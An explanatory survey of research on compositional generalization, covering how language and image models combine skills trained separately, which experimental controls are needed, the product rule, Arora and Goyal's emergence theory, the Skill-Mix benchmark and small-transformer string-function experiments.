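# Training on one task, then another: when large models combine skills nobody trained them to combine

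## What counts as combining two trained skills

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text and can answer questions, write code or follow instructions. Engineers train it in stages, often on one kind of task after another. The trained model can sometimes solve a problem that requires two of its skills together, even though no training example combined them. This is usually called compositional generalization.

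Let f be a function that deletes repeated neighbours in a string of letters, so that "aab" becomes "ab", and let g be a function that puts brackets round every letter, so that "ab" becomes "«a»«b»". A model learns f in one stage of training and g in the next, and is then asked for g(f("aab")). The correct answer is "«a»«b»". A model that skips f will bracket all three letters, and so will a model that applies the functions in the wrong order, because once the brackets are in place no two neighbours are alike.

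Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 such functions, including these two, and taught them all together to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta. The split into an f stage and a g stage is therefore a simplification. In their second stage, the model practiced nesting functions, and when they used reinforcement learning, this practice carried over to nestings it had not been trained on.

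### Training stages and terms

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then imitates example answers it is given. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers, and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn a reward, such as a point for a correct final string. In rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which combines elements of both, the model produces answers, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model imitates the rest.

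Yuan and colleagues used RFT to teach their functions. They showed the model a function's code, collected ten answers to each of 50,000 problems, and kept the correct ones. Before training on these answers, they deleted the code from the prompts, so the model had to associate the function's behaviour with only a name, such as "func_16". The answers included a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. This matters for combining skills because the model can apply the second skill to the written result of the first.

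In sequential training, a model is trained on task A and then on task B, whereas mixed training interleaves examples of both. Sequential training can cause forgetting, in which later training damages an earlier skill.

A and B are the component skills, which many papers call atomic or primitive. A task that needs both is a combined task ("composed" and "compound" are also common). It is an untrained combination if the training data included examples of each component but none of the combined task. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) write (1,0) for a problem that has only the first of two requirements and (0,1) for one that has only the second. Training covers (1,0) and (0,1), and the test is (1,1), which has both.

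### Chaining, joint use and application

In chaining, the output of A becomes the input of B, so an early mistake makes every later result wrong. The string functions work this way, and so do the digit puzzles in *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), where one skill shifts a row of digits to the left and another swaps neighbouring pairs. The shift turns 26647378 into 66473782, and the swap then gives 66747328.

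Chains also differ in how hard they are to manage. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) draw each task as a graph of steps and sort the graphs into levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks repeat a single skill, such as inserting one number after another into a sorted tree. Harder ones switch between insertion and deletion. In the hardest, the work splits into branches, and the model must later fetch and merge their results. Kong and colleagues similarly separate skills from what they call routing, the choice of which intermediate result goes where. A model could master A and B but still lack the routing, in which case more practice on A or B alone might not help.

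Joint use has no such order, because one answer must satisfy A and B at once. For example, a sentence about gardening might have to contain both a metaphor and a rhetorical question. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with Skill-Mix, a benchmark in which a model must show several named language skills in a short text. They trained on literary devices and on rhetorical devices separately, then asked for one sentence with a device of each sort. A model can succeed partially here, for example by producing the metaphor but not the question, so Yin and colleagues also report the fraction of skills that appear. The measurement is less exact, because no program can check a metaphor the way it checks a string. In *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, the grader is itself a language model, GPT-5.

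Some researchers would not count chaining two skills as combining them. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of mathematics problems, requires that a test problem fuse its component skills instead of using them one after the other. In one example, a model is trained to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and to find the roots of a polynomial. It is then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The first factors into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and the second into (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. The model has to extend the idea of a largest shared factor from numbers to polynomials, and can't just pass the result of an integer calculation to a root-finder. This is closer to what people admire in a mathematician than g(f(x)) is. But a failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to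 adapt one skill to a new kind of object rather than unable to combine two.

Application means combining a trained fact with a trained behaviour. For example, a training document states that Pangolin, an invented chatbot, answers in German, but no training example shows Pangolin answering anything. When a later prompt names Pangolin and asks a question in English, a model that connects the fact with its ability to write German will reply in German. *Taken out of context* (2023) introduced this test, using seven such chatbots with 100 questions each. When the training set only repeated the descriptions, the model behaved as described at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. Other runs in the same paper did produce the effect, and more of it in larger models. Short summaries, such as the one in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), mention only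 the success, which makes application look easier than it was.

The model in that experiment learned German during pretraining. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) is closer to an A-then-B design. It first trains a model on facts about invented chatbots, then fine-tunes it on examples of one chatbot's behaviour, and tests whether the model can use the earlier facts to work out which chatbot it is being trained to imitate.

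### The comparison a convincing experiment needs

A model trained on A and then on B may solve a combined task without combining the two skills, either because the task doesn't really need A or because the starting model could already do it. If the model fails, it may be unable to combine the skills, or training on B may have erased the skill learned from A. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing five versions of the same starting model on combinations absent from their training data.

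| Training | What its score on untrained combinations is for |
|---|---|
| A only | A high score means that the model already had B, or that the task does not need B |
| B only | A high score means that the model already had A, or that the task does not need A |
| A, then B | The case in question |
| A and B mixed | A score well above that of "A, then B" points to the order of training, and probably to forgetting |
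| The combined task itself | A low score means that the task is too hard for this model even with practice, or that the test is faulty |

The last version needs several skills of type A and several of type B, so that the model can practise some pairings while the experimenter holds back others for testing. If there were only one of each, training on their single pairing would leave nothing to test.

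Published studies tend to run parts of this design. *Skill Neologisms* includes the single-skill models, each trained on one language skill with the other held out, and tests them on 50 prompts that need both. He and colleagues compare component-only training with training on the combined task, using the same number of training steps for both. *ACLArena* (2026) trains one model on mathematics, search, e-commerce and instruction following in turn and scores it after every stage.

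Yin and colleagues' results show how much these choices matter. They trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks, finding the next letter of the alphabet and multiplying the numeric codes of letters, but never on problems that combined them. When they trained a separate copy on each task and merged the copies by adding up the changes to their weights, the merged model solved 70.4% of the combined problems. A model trained on a mix of the same data solved 3.6%. On another pair of tasks, mixed training did slightly better than merging, with 60.9% against 54.8%. Someone who tested only one method on one pair could have confidently concluded either that the skills combine or that they don't.

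Each component skill also needs its own score. If a model gets A right 90% of the time and B right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it should get the chain right about 81% of the time. Only a score clearly below that product suggests trouble with combining. *When Skills Fail to Compose* applies this test to its digit puzzles, and also runs A and passes its output to B in a fresh call. Across all the models tested, the average score over pairs of skills was at most 7.6% in one call and between 88.2% and 100% in two. Learning B could not have overwritten A, because the base model stayed frozen and each skill had its own small block of learned inputs. The comparison still slightly favors the two-call method, which gets extra computation and has the intermediate result written out.

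Another common measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, or about 63% for k = 100. So pass@1 measures how dependable a skill is, while pass@100 shows whether the model can produce it at all. As Yuan and colleagues note, any reasonable model would in theory reach 100% with unlimited tries, so k has to be a number someone might use in practice.

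### What "absent from the data" has to mean

An untrained combination should join components that the model saw in training but never saw combined in that way. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives a strict version of this requirement. If C is the set of combinations, P the set of components and R the set of rules for joining them, then C_train ∩ C_test = ∅, P_test ⊆ P_train and R_test ⊆ R_train. For example, a model that has seen "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" could be tested on "jump twice and turn left". If a component were missing from training, the test would measure how the model handles a new component instead of a new combination, as *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) points out for image generators.

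The condition on R is easy to miss, but much of the disagreement in this field depends on it. Under this condition, the model has already practised combining skills, though not these particular ones. A harder test withholds every example of combining. *Select and Improve* (2026) compares the two situations in chained algebra problems. RL extended the skill to longer chains when the earlier SFT data included some two-part chains, but it brought no improvement when the data included none, even though the model had the individual sub-skills. A paper that reports on "unseen combinations" may have used either test.

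A problem with five steps instead of three may be new only in its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) complain in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that researchers often confuse this kind of novelty with combining known skills.

A new pairing of skills can also be equivalent to something the model has already learned. Reversing a word and then sorting its letters gives the same result as sorting alone, so a model that ignores the reversal still scores full marks. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found that this accounts for most of the apparent success of models that output only a final answer. When they ensured that no test combination computed the same function as a training combination, the accuracy of those models fell to near zero. They argue persuasively that "unseen" should mean a new overall function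 from input to output.

### What the model may have read already

All of this assumes that the experimenter knows what the training data contained. That is true for small models trained from scratch, but mostly not for models with web-scale pretraining. Pruthi and colleagues name this as a central difficulty, because a high score may reflect real combination, or the same combination may have appeared on a web page in the pretraining data. A researcher can fine-tune on geometry and then on programming, carefully keep the two apart, and still be testing something that thousands of tutorials explain.

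To avoid contamination from pretraining data, researchers often use invented tasks. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) uses only an artificial domain, and Pruthi and colleagues use random lookup tables, which swap each letter for another by an arbitrary rule that no web page could contain. Yuan and colleagues took a milder step and gave their functions meaningless names. Yin and colleagues instead tested their models for contamination. The combined tasks looked statistically unfamiliar to the models, and accuracy mostly stayed low even with a few worked examples in the prompt, though Qwen2.5-7B reached 21.3% on one task.

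None of these precautions is complete for a pretrained model. Several of Yuan and colleagues' functions are everyday operations, such as reversing a string or removing its vowels, and a model that has read a lot of code has surely read nested function calls. Meaningless names hide which operation each function performs, but they don't remove whatever the model already knows about nesting. Training a model from scratch on random tables avoids this problem, but the task is then far from anything people use models for. Yuan and colleagues concede that their string tasks also differ from real reasoning, where the boundaries between skills are less clear.

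### Three senses of "unexpected"

People who call a combination unexpected may mean that nobody trained the model for it. This is a claim about the training data, and all the doubts above apply to it when the model is pretrained.

They may mean that nobody forecast it. That is a claim about people, and only a prediction written down beforehand can settle it. *When Skills Fail to Compose* has a modest example. The team had logged a prediction that the earlier of two skills would drop out. In tasks where the model edits a record, the reverse happened: the earlier edit survived in 60.3% to 71.5% of outputs and the later one in only 10.1% to 30.2%. Without the log, either result would have been easy to explain afterwards. The long dispute over emergent abilities, where smaller models perform near chance and larger ones well above it, is largely about surprise in this sense.

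Or they may mean that the model already had the ability, but nobody had noticed because they hadn't tested for it or had tried only once. Before Yuan and colleagues' model had any practice at nesting, it often solved the easier string problems in at least one of many samples, which a single try would have missed. Elicitation means bringing out an ability that a model already has, through prompting, tools or light training.

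A combination can fit one of these senses but not another. Yuan and colleagues began with the hypothesis that their model would learn to nest functions it had not practised together, so the result was untrained but predicted. If a combination appears in an obscure part of the pretraining text, the model did train on it, though everyone may still be surprised. A developer can also correctly predict that two skills will combine, test them only separately before release, and learn from a user that they combine.

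## Why theory expects untrained combinations

If a task needs k skills and a model applies each one correctly with probability p, with independent errors, it completes the task with probability pᵏ. By this product rule, two skills at 90% would give a combined score of about 81%. The rule does not depend on whether the model was trained on the combination. If it held exactly, a model that had learned skills A and B separately could do both together as soon as it did each reliably.

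| Success with each skill (p) | Two skills (p²) | Five skills (p⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Each row adds the same 10 points to the component skills, but the five-skill score gains about 5 points in the first step and 26 in the last. On a test of 20 five-skill problems, a model with p = 0.5 has a slightly better than even chance of solving none. Someone who tests only the combined task will therefore see no ability for a long time and then a sudden jump, even though the component skills improved steadily. Researchers have observed this multiplicative growth in small image generators, but some of the jumps reported in large language models may come from the way a test is scored.

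### Where independence fails

Models often make mistakes with different skills on the same problems, which raises the combined score. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and a model uses each of two skills correctly on all the easy problems and 60% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. It uses both correctly on all the easy problems and 36% of the hard ones, or 68% overall, compared with the 64% (80% × 80%) that the rule predicts.

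Tests on language models have mostly found errors in the other direction. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) joined grade-school word problems in pairs, so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. Most models scored lower on the 1,200 pairs than the product of their scores on the separate problems. The cheaper models in a family did about as well as the larger ones on single problems, but their shortfall on pairs was 2 to 12 times as large.

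Distraction caused part of the shortfall, since some models got the first problem wrong just because the prompt also contained a second one. Other models solved the first problem but then got the second wrong. They did this much less often when the two problems in the prompt were unrelated, so the main difficulty was using the earlier result. A skill's p can be higher when a researcher measures the skill alone than when a model has to combine it with another.

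The gap can be large even when the components are nearly perfect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests small models on 20 two-step questions, such as naming the capital of Hamlet's country. Qwen3-1.7B answered every single-step question correctly but only 12 of the 20 combined ones, and two other small models did about the same. The models typically stopped after the first step, answering "Denmark" in this example. The test is short, but the rule predicts a score of 19 or 20. On *AgentCoMa* (2025), a benchmark whose problems combine a commonsense step with an arithmetic step, models averaged 51% on the combined questions, 29 points lower than their results on the separate steps would suggest. The gap was just as large in models trained with RL to reason at length.

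Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a starker failure in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*. They had a strong model break 354 mathematics problems into intermediate steps. Six other models then attempted each step alone, and the whole problem with increasing help, up to a list of all the steps and their answers. In 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, it solved every tested step but still failed the whole problem at every level of help. The range fell to 24–37% after Wang and colleagues removed likely grading errors.

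These shares come from a set of problems chosen to be hard, since Wang and colleagues kept only those on which one particular model had solved the steps but failed the whole. A model also passed a step if it succeeded at least once in eight attempts, so its p could still be low. They never tested the final step, combining the intermediate results, because its answer would have given away the solution. Some of the failures could therefore come from the difficulty of that step. Still, on one problem they examined closely, Qwen3-8B solved both steps in all eight attempts, yet failed the whole problem in all eight attempts even when given both answers.

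Adding a factor c for combining skills could repair the rule, making success c × pᵏ. Kong and colleagues separate routing from skills, so routing would belong in c.

### From prediction loss to combined skills

The product rule takes the component skills as given. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) try to derive both these skills and their combinations from how prediction improves as models grow.

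Arora and Goyal picture language as a network that links short pieces of text to the skills a reader needs to understand them. Each piece needs k skills, drawn at random from a long list. In the classic sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," a reader needs grammar, an understanding of causes, and some knowledge of councils and demonstrations to work out who "they" are. Their theory assumes that multiple-choice questions can test this understanding. A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on questions about texts that need that skill, and its competence on a pair of skills is its success rate on questions about texts that need both.

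The next step connects these questions to the loss, the penalty a model incurs for giving low probability to the word that actually comes next. For one family of models, the loss follows the formula

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D the number of tokens in its training data. The constant 1.61 reflects the fact that writers have real choices, so no model could predict every word. The rest is excess loss, and it falls by roughly half when N and D both grow tenfold. A model that is split evenly over who "they" are incurs excess loss where an informed reader would incur none. Arora and Goyal assume that this holds in general, so that the average loss on the comprehension questions stays within a small factor of the excess loss. They prove only that suitable questions exist, and they admit that the ones in the proof are fairly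 artificial.

If the average loss on the questions is δ, then at most a fraction 2δ of the texts can have a loss of 1/2 or more. Call these texts the errors and their fraction θ. It would be convenient to assume that the errors spread evenly over the skills, but they could all fall on texts that share the same few skills. Arora and Goyal's main theorem limits how badly this can go. For suitable numbers α and β, at least a fraction 1 − α of the skills have no more than βθ of their texts among the errors. In a slightly more compact form than theirs, the condition is

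k × θ × D(αβ‖α) > H(θ).

H(θ) measures how many different sets of texts could be the errors. D(αβ‖α), which is unrelated to the D used for data, measures how unlikely it is that a fraction α of the skills would receive a fraction αβ of the lines from any one such set. When the left side is larger, this improbability outweighs the number of possible sets, so almost no random network contains a bad set.

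Suppose each text needs eight skills and the model makes errors on 10% of texts. The condition guarantees that at least 80% of skills have error rates of about 31% or less. If the model makes errors on only 5% of texts, that limit drops to about 16.5%. The limit also falls when texts need more skills. With 16 skills per text and errors on 10% of texts, it is about 24%. Arora and Goyal conclude that complex text should teach skills more efficiently than simple text, provided the loss falls equally fast on both.

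The argument extends from single skills to pairs of skills by joining texts two at a time. A joined text counts as an error if either half does, so a model with errors on 5% of single texts has errors on at most 10% of joined ones. Each joined text involves 16 skills, or eight random pairs. Treating each pair as a skill gives the same case as before, with k = 8 and θ = 10%, so at least 80% of *pairs* have error rates of about 31% or less. Halving the loss therefore gives pairs the same guarantee that single skills had before.

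The same argument works for larger groups. Each tenfold increase in scale halves the excess loss, so after one increase the model should be as good at pairs of skills as it was at single skills, after two at groups of four, and after three at groups of eight. Arora and Goyal give an example with 10,000 skills and a model that is good at single skills after training on 10¹⁰ tokens. A model trained on 10¹³ tokens should then be good at most groups of eight. There are about 10³² such groups, far more than the training text could contain, so the model must handle many that it never saw.

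### What carries the result, and where it stops

The theorem depends mainly on texts mixing skills at random. If texts about chess never needed chemistry, the links between skills and texts would no longer be random, and the theorem would not cover a question that needs both. Arora and Goyal allow some skills and texts to be more frequent than others, and models improve sooner at the more common skills. They also allow separate clusters of text, such as news and mathematics, but cannot predict how fast the loss will fall within each one. The guarantee applies only to texts like those in the training data, and even there some skills and combinations remain unlearned.

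The pasting step is also limited, because a pasted text keeps the old questions about its two halves and gains no new ones. A model can therefore be credited with a pair of skills without answering any question that requires applying one skill to the result of the other, which is the whole difficulty in a chain such as g(f(x)).

These conditions describe a single pretraining run on mixed text. Training on A and then on B violates them, because the first stage has texts that need A, the second has texts that need B, and neither has texts that need both. A combined task is therefore outside the training distribution. The loss formula doesn't cover this case either, because it describes how loss falls on a single body of data and doesn't account for forgetting.

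The theory can be reconciled with experiments in which models needed practice at combining skills, such as the chained-algebra experiment in *Select and Improve*, where RL helped only after some practice with two-part chains. Arora and Goyal's imagined model gets such practice constantly, because every text it reads combines k skills, but it has no practice with most of the particular combinations.

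### Skill-Mix

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) built a test based on this theory in *SKILL-MIX*. They collected 101 language skills that appear on Wikipedia and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and dueling. For each trial, they picked k skills and one topic at random and asked a model to write at most k − 1 sentences on the topic that showed all the skills. The model could revise its first answer. GPT-4 then gave one point for each skill shown and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length. The model answered each request three times and they kept only the best result, so the scores are higher than a single try would give on average.

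The table gives the share of requests that earned full marks with GPT-4 as grader.

| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, stricter version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |

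The stricter version leaves out 17 common skills and gives no point for a skill that the text mentions by name. As the theory predicts, the larger LLaMA-2 models do better on pairs, but at k = 3 the scores are too close to zero to show whether the number of skills a model can combine doubles with each tenfold increase.

GPT-4's scores also allow a rough check of the product rule. At k = 3, it earned 88% of the skill points, so the rule predicts full marks 68% of the time (0.88³), which matches the observed share. At k = 5, it earned 86%, so the rule predicts 47%, but the observed share was 36%. The share of skill points fell from 96% at k = 2 to 84% at k = 6, so each skill became harder to show as more had to fit into the text.

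Yu and colleagues then asked whether GPT-4 could have seen these combinations in training. They took RedPajama, an open collection of web text, as a stand-in for its unpublished training data. After removing the common skills, they estimated that an average skill appears in at most 1.44% of short passages and an average topic in at most 0.22%, and that the collection has at most 50 billion sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages with five given skills and a given topic is at most

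0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 0.07.

No more than about 7% of the five-skill combinations should appear in the text, but GPT-4 earned full marks on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every combination that appears there, over a third of its successes must have been on new ones. With six skills, the expected number of appearances per combination falls to 0.001, while GPT-4's success rate was 8%, so nearly all its successes must have been on new combinations.

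The argument for five skills is weak. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, put the limit at 11% for a training set of two trillion tokens, which leaves GPT-4 almost no margin, and they note that GPT-4 may have trained on more tokens than that. The argument for six skills is much stronger. On the same assumptions, the training data would have to reach nearly 100 trillion tokens before chance appearances could account for the 8%. The main weakness is the assumption that skills appear independently of each other, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. Rhetorical devices and fallacies probably cluster in certain kinds of writing, which would make the larger combinations more common than the formula implies.

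### Practice at combining

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether smaller models could learn to combine skills from examples. After they trained LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on texts that each showed a single skill, its success rate on single skills rose from 52% to 87%. By the product rule, it should then have succeeded on about 76% of pairs. With the literary and rhetorical skills, it succeeded on 15% of pairs, slightly less than before training. But the same kind of training raised the success rate on pairs from 18% to 43% for Mistral-7B, another small model.

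Training on examples of combined skills made a much bigger difference. Zhao and colleagues added texts that combined two or three literary and rhetorical skills, then tested LLaMA-2 on other categories, such as logic and theory of mind, which it had practised only one skill at a time. Its success rate at combining three of these skills rose from 4% to 37%. When the skills were drawn from all categories, its success rate at combining four rose from 1% to 15%, although no training text had combined more than three. They call what the model learned a meta-skill, and point out that Arora and Goyal's theory doesn't cover it, because that theory limits a model to combinations no larger than those in its training texts. In the repaired product rule, this training raised c.

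The success reported in *Skill Neologisms* fits the same reading. The experiment stored two logical skills in separate new vocabulary items, and a small Llama model could then use both in one text without having trained on the pair. But the training texts for each skill often included one or two other skills, so the model had already trained on combining each skill with others.

### Is writing such a text a test of reasoning?

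A sceptic can object that Skill-Mix is more like a word game than a test of reasoning. A text can contain a metaphor in one clause and a red herring in the next without either depending on the other, and there is no single right answer. The grading is also subjective. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat scores 28% on pairs of skills when GPT-4 grades it, but 90% when it grades itself. Five human experts disagreed with one another about as much as GPT-4 disagreed with their average.

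Yu and colleagues reply that the task is demanding because of its constraints. The writer has to find an imaginary situation in which all the skills fit naturally into a few sentences, and the researchers needed over seven minutes per answer when they tried it with four skills. Random draws make it hard to prepare for the test by memorizing answers. The test also revealed differences that other tests had missed. Falcon-180B-Chat ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on a popular leaderboard but did worse on this test. Yu and colleagues claim to measure only one kind of combination, and Zhao and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions to language skills.

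This is a reasonable defence of Skill-Mix as a test of using skills jointly, but the test still doesn't provide evidence about chaining them. Skill-Mix also doesn't directly test Arora and Goyal's theorem, because the theorem is about answering questions on ordinary text, while Skill-Mix requires models to write new text.

*AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024) answers part of the objection by applying the idea to mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. Language models and human experts wrote MATH², a set of 210 questions that each need two different skills from the MATH benchmark. If p is a model's MATH score, the product rule predicts a MATH² score of p². GPT-4o scored 77.5% on MATH, which predicts 60.1% on MATH², and it scored 60.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.4% against a prediction of 48.8%. A small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored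 63.4% against a prediction of 52.9%.

The agreement is striking, but the test wasn't designed to measure it neutrally. The experts often picked questions that language models had answered wrongly, and they edited 130 of the 210, in some cases to make them harder. Many MATH problems also require several skills, so a model's MATH score is only a rough measure of its success with a single skill.

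## Experiments on small models trained from scratch

A researcher who generates all the training data and starts from random weights knows which combinations the model never saw. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), for example, the data describe an invented world with 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The model trains on every fact alone ("Who is Barack's wife?") and on two-step questions ("What is the birthplace of Barack's wife?"), but 2,000 of the facts appear in no two-step training question. If the model later answers two-step questions about those facts, it can't be repeating a combination from its training data. Researchers can also add or remove particular examples to see which ones matter.

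### Chains of string functions

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, on strings of six symbols. Each prompt listed five functions to apply in order, and each function swapped every symbol for another according to a fixed table. Each position in the chain had its own set of four functions, but could instead hold one that changes nothing. This gives 20 functions, not counting the one that changes nothing, and 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains.

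| Chains in the training data | What the model wrote | Result on the 3,125 chains |
|---|---|---|
| 21 chains with at most one real function each | Every intermediate string | Did not combine functions |
| The same 21, plus 10 longer chains | Every intermediate string | Succeeded on nearly all |
| About 100 random chains | Every intermediate string | Almost perfect |
| 2,000 random chains | Only the final string | Did not extend to the remaining chains |

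The model in the first row had practised all 20 functions but had never seen two of them in one chain. Adding ten longer chains to the training data, each shown on many different strings, produced the improvement. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught LLaMA-2 to combine writing skills, but the models here had no pretraining that could have supplied part of the practice. The type of network also mattered, since an LSTM, an older design that reads text one symbol at a time, failed on the same data.

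*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) reports a similar jump in another task, where a transformer predicts the results of actions in an invented world. The world follows rules, such as one action undoing another, so a model that has learned a rule can work out moves it never saw. Models trained on single actions could hardly do this. When training included sequences of two actions, with the state in between hidden, accuracy on unseen moves rose to at least 93% for the undoing rule. The model knew all the trained moves after about 1,200 training steps but needed about 16,000 to get half of the unseen ones right. But no model learned the rule that repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start, even after training on sequences of up to eight actions.

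### Why writing out the steps helps

A transformer computes each new symbol in one pass through a fixed series of layers. If it writes down the string after each function, it can use all the layers again for the next function. Ramesh and colleagues examined a model with a single layer and found that one part of the layer looked up the name of the next function and the symbol to change, and the other part made the change. The model repeated this routine for every step, so it needed to learn the routine only once.

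A model that writes only the final string has to apply all five functions in one pass. To apply f and then g, it needs f in an earlier layer than g, so to handle the reverse order as well, it needs another copy of f in a layer after g. Ramesh and colleagues prove that a transformer with enough layers could do this for every chain, but none of their training runs produced such a solution.

Pruthi and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test with six random substitutions and no function that leaves the string unchanged. Models that output only the final string learned 24 of the 30 possible ordered pairs perfectly in training but scored 0% on the other six. They also scored 0% on unseen chains of up to six functions, while models that wrote out the steps were almost perfect. Ramesh and colleagues' answer-only models had scored above zero, but their average score included chains from the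 training data. With 2,000 of the 3,125 chains in that data, memorization alone could account for a score of 64%.

With everyday functions such as sorting and picking out vowels, answer-only models do much better because some chains are equivalent. Pruthi and colleagues varied the share of test chains that had an equivalent in the training data. Accuracy was 0.4% when none had one, 10% when half did, 45% when 70% did, and 78% when all did. Equivalence can also mislead people about models that write out their steps, because on these functions the models sometimes reached the right final string through wrong intermediate ones.

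Pruthi and colleagues conclude that answer-only models fail whenever a chain does something new overall, but a result from Ramesh and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this. They paired 25 substitutions with 25 functions that rearrange the six positions, and a model trained on 250 of the 625 pairs could do all of them without writing any steps. Each pair does something different to the string, so equivalence can't explain the success. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that it worked because one function changes what the symbols are and the other changes where they are. The order makes no difference to the result, so neither function needs the other's output. If they are right, computing a chain in a single pass is a problem mainly when one step depends on another.

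### Which combinations the training data need

Models trained to combine functions can still fail when the functions appear in a new order. In Ramesh and colleagues' main experiment, each of the five places in a chain had its own menu of functions, so a function from the second place's menu never appeared in the fourth. Allowing any function in any place raises the number of possible chains from 3,125 to 21⁵, or about 4.1 million. Models trained only on the usual order failed on the other chains, although they had learned every function and had combined them in thousands of ways. Adding 100 chains in unusual orders to the training data helped somewhat, but it helped less when more functions were out of their usual place.

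Pruthi and colleagues turn this into a measurement, which they call module coverage. For a chain of k functions, they compare how often each function f appears at each place j in the test and in training:

D = (1/k) × Σⱼ Σ_f P_test(f at j) × log[P_test(f at j) / P_train(f at j)].

D is zero when the training and test sets match, and it grows when the test puts functions in positions where they were rare in training. To vary D, Pruthi and colleagues favoured half of the functions at each position in training and the other half in the test, with weights of up to 220 to 1. Accuracy fell steadily as D rose, even for models that wrote out their steps. The most skewed sampling also cut the number of distinct training chains from 360 to 50, but having fewer chains explained only part of the decline.

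They did the same for neighbouring functions. With the random substitutions, the models did well on pairs that were rare in training, and did worse mainly on pairs that were almost entirely absent from it. A training set therefore doesn't need to include most combinations, but it should include each component in the roles it will have later, because a skill that a model has only used as a first step is unlikely to work well as a second.

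Models that wrote out their steps did well on chains close to the length they had trained on and worse on others. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this mostly to coverage too. They filled the empty places in shorter chains with the function that changes nothing, which altered how often every other function appeared at each place.

### Combining shape, size and colour

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied how an image generator learns to combine properties during training. They trained a diffusion model, which makes a picture by gradually removing noise, on images of simple shapes. The training set had large red circles and three variations that each changed one property: large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles. The researchers tested whether the model could generate the other four combinations of shape, size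 and color. Three of these differ from the large red circle in two properties, and the small blue triangle differs in all three.

The model got shapes and sizes roughly right by its fourth pass through the data but kept drawing in red until about the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, it began to produce pictures with two changes. The small blue triangle appeared quite suddenly around the fortieth.

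Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities, according to three classifiers, that its shape, size and colour were right. While the model's score for colour stayed low, it held down the product, so gains in shape and size hardly showed. The product rule explains this, but some of the apparent suddenness comes from the choice of score. When they gave each property separate credit, the same training run showed smooth progress. The product is still the better measure of success for someone who wants a small blue triangle and has no use for a small red one.

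Okawa and colleagues add a simple model of the delay. Suppose a task needs n skills, and at each training step the network learns each missing skill with probability p. By step t it has all of them with probability (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ. If p is 5%, the chance of having any one skill is just over 50% after 14 steps. The chance of having ten skills is then only about 0.1%, but it reaches 50% by step 53. With 100 skills, it reaches 50% by step 97. The wait grows only with the logarithm of the number of skills, so a network that keeps learning could gain many combined abilities in a fairly short period. The calculation assumes that skills arrive independently, never disappear and combine without practice. The last assumption fails for the string model that had learned 20 functions but could not chain two of them.

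The number of examples also mattered. The model learned to change colour with about ten large blue circles, but it needed more red triangles to learn to change shape and made little progress until it had them. Okawa and colleagues suggest that developers who remove harmful images from training data may not need to find every one, as long as the number left stays below such a threshold. The two thresholds differed even in this simple setting, so guessing one for a real model would be risky.

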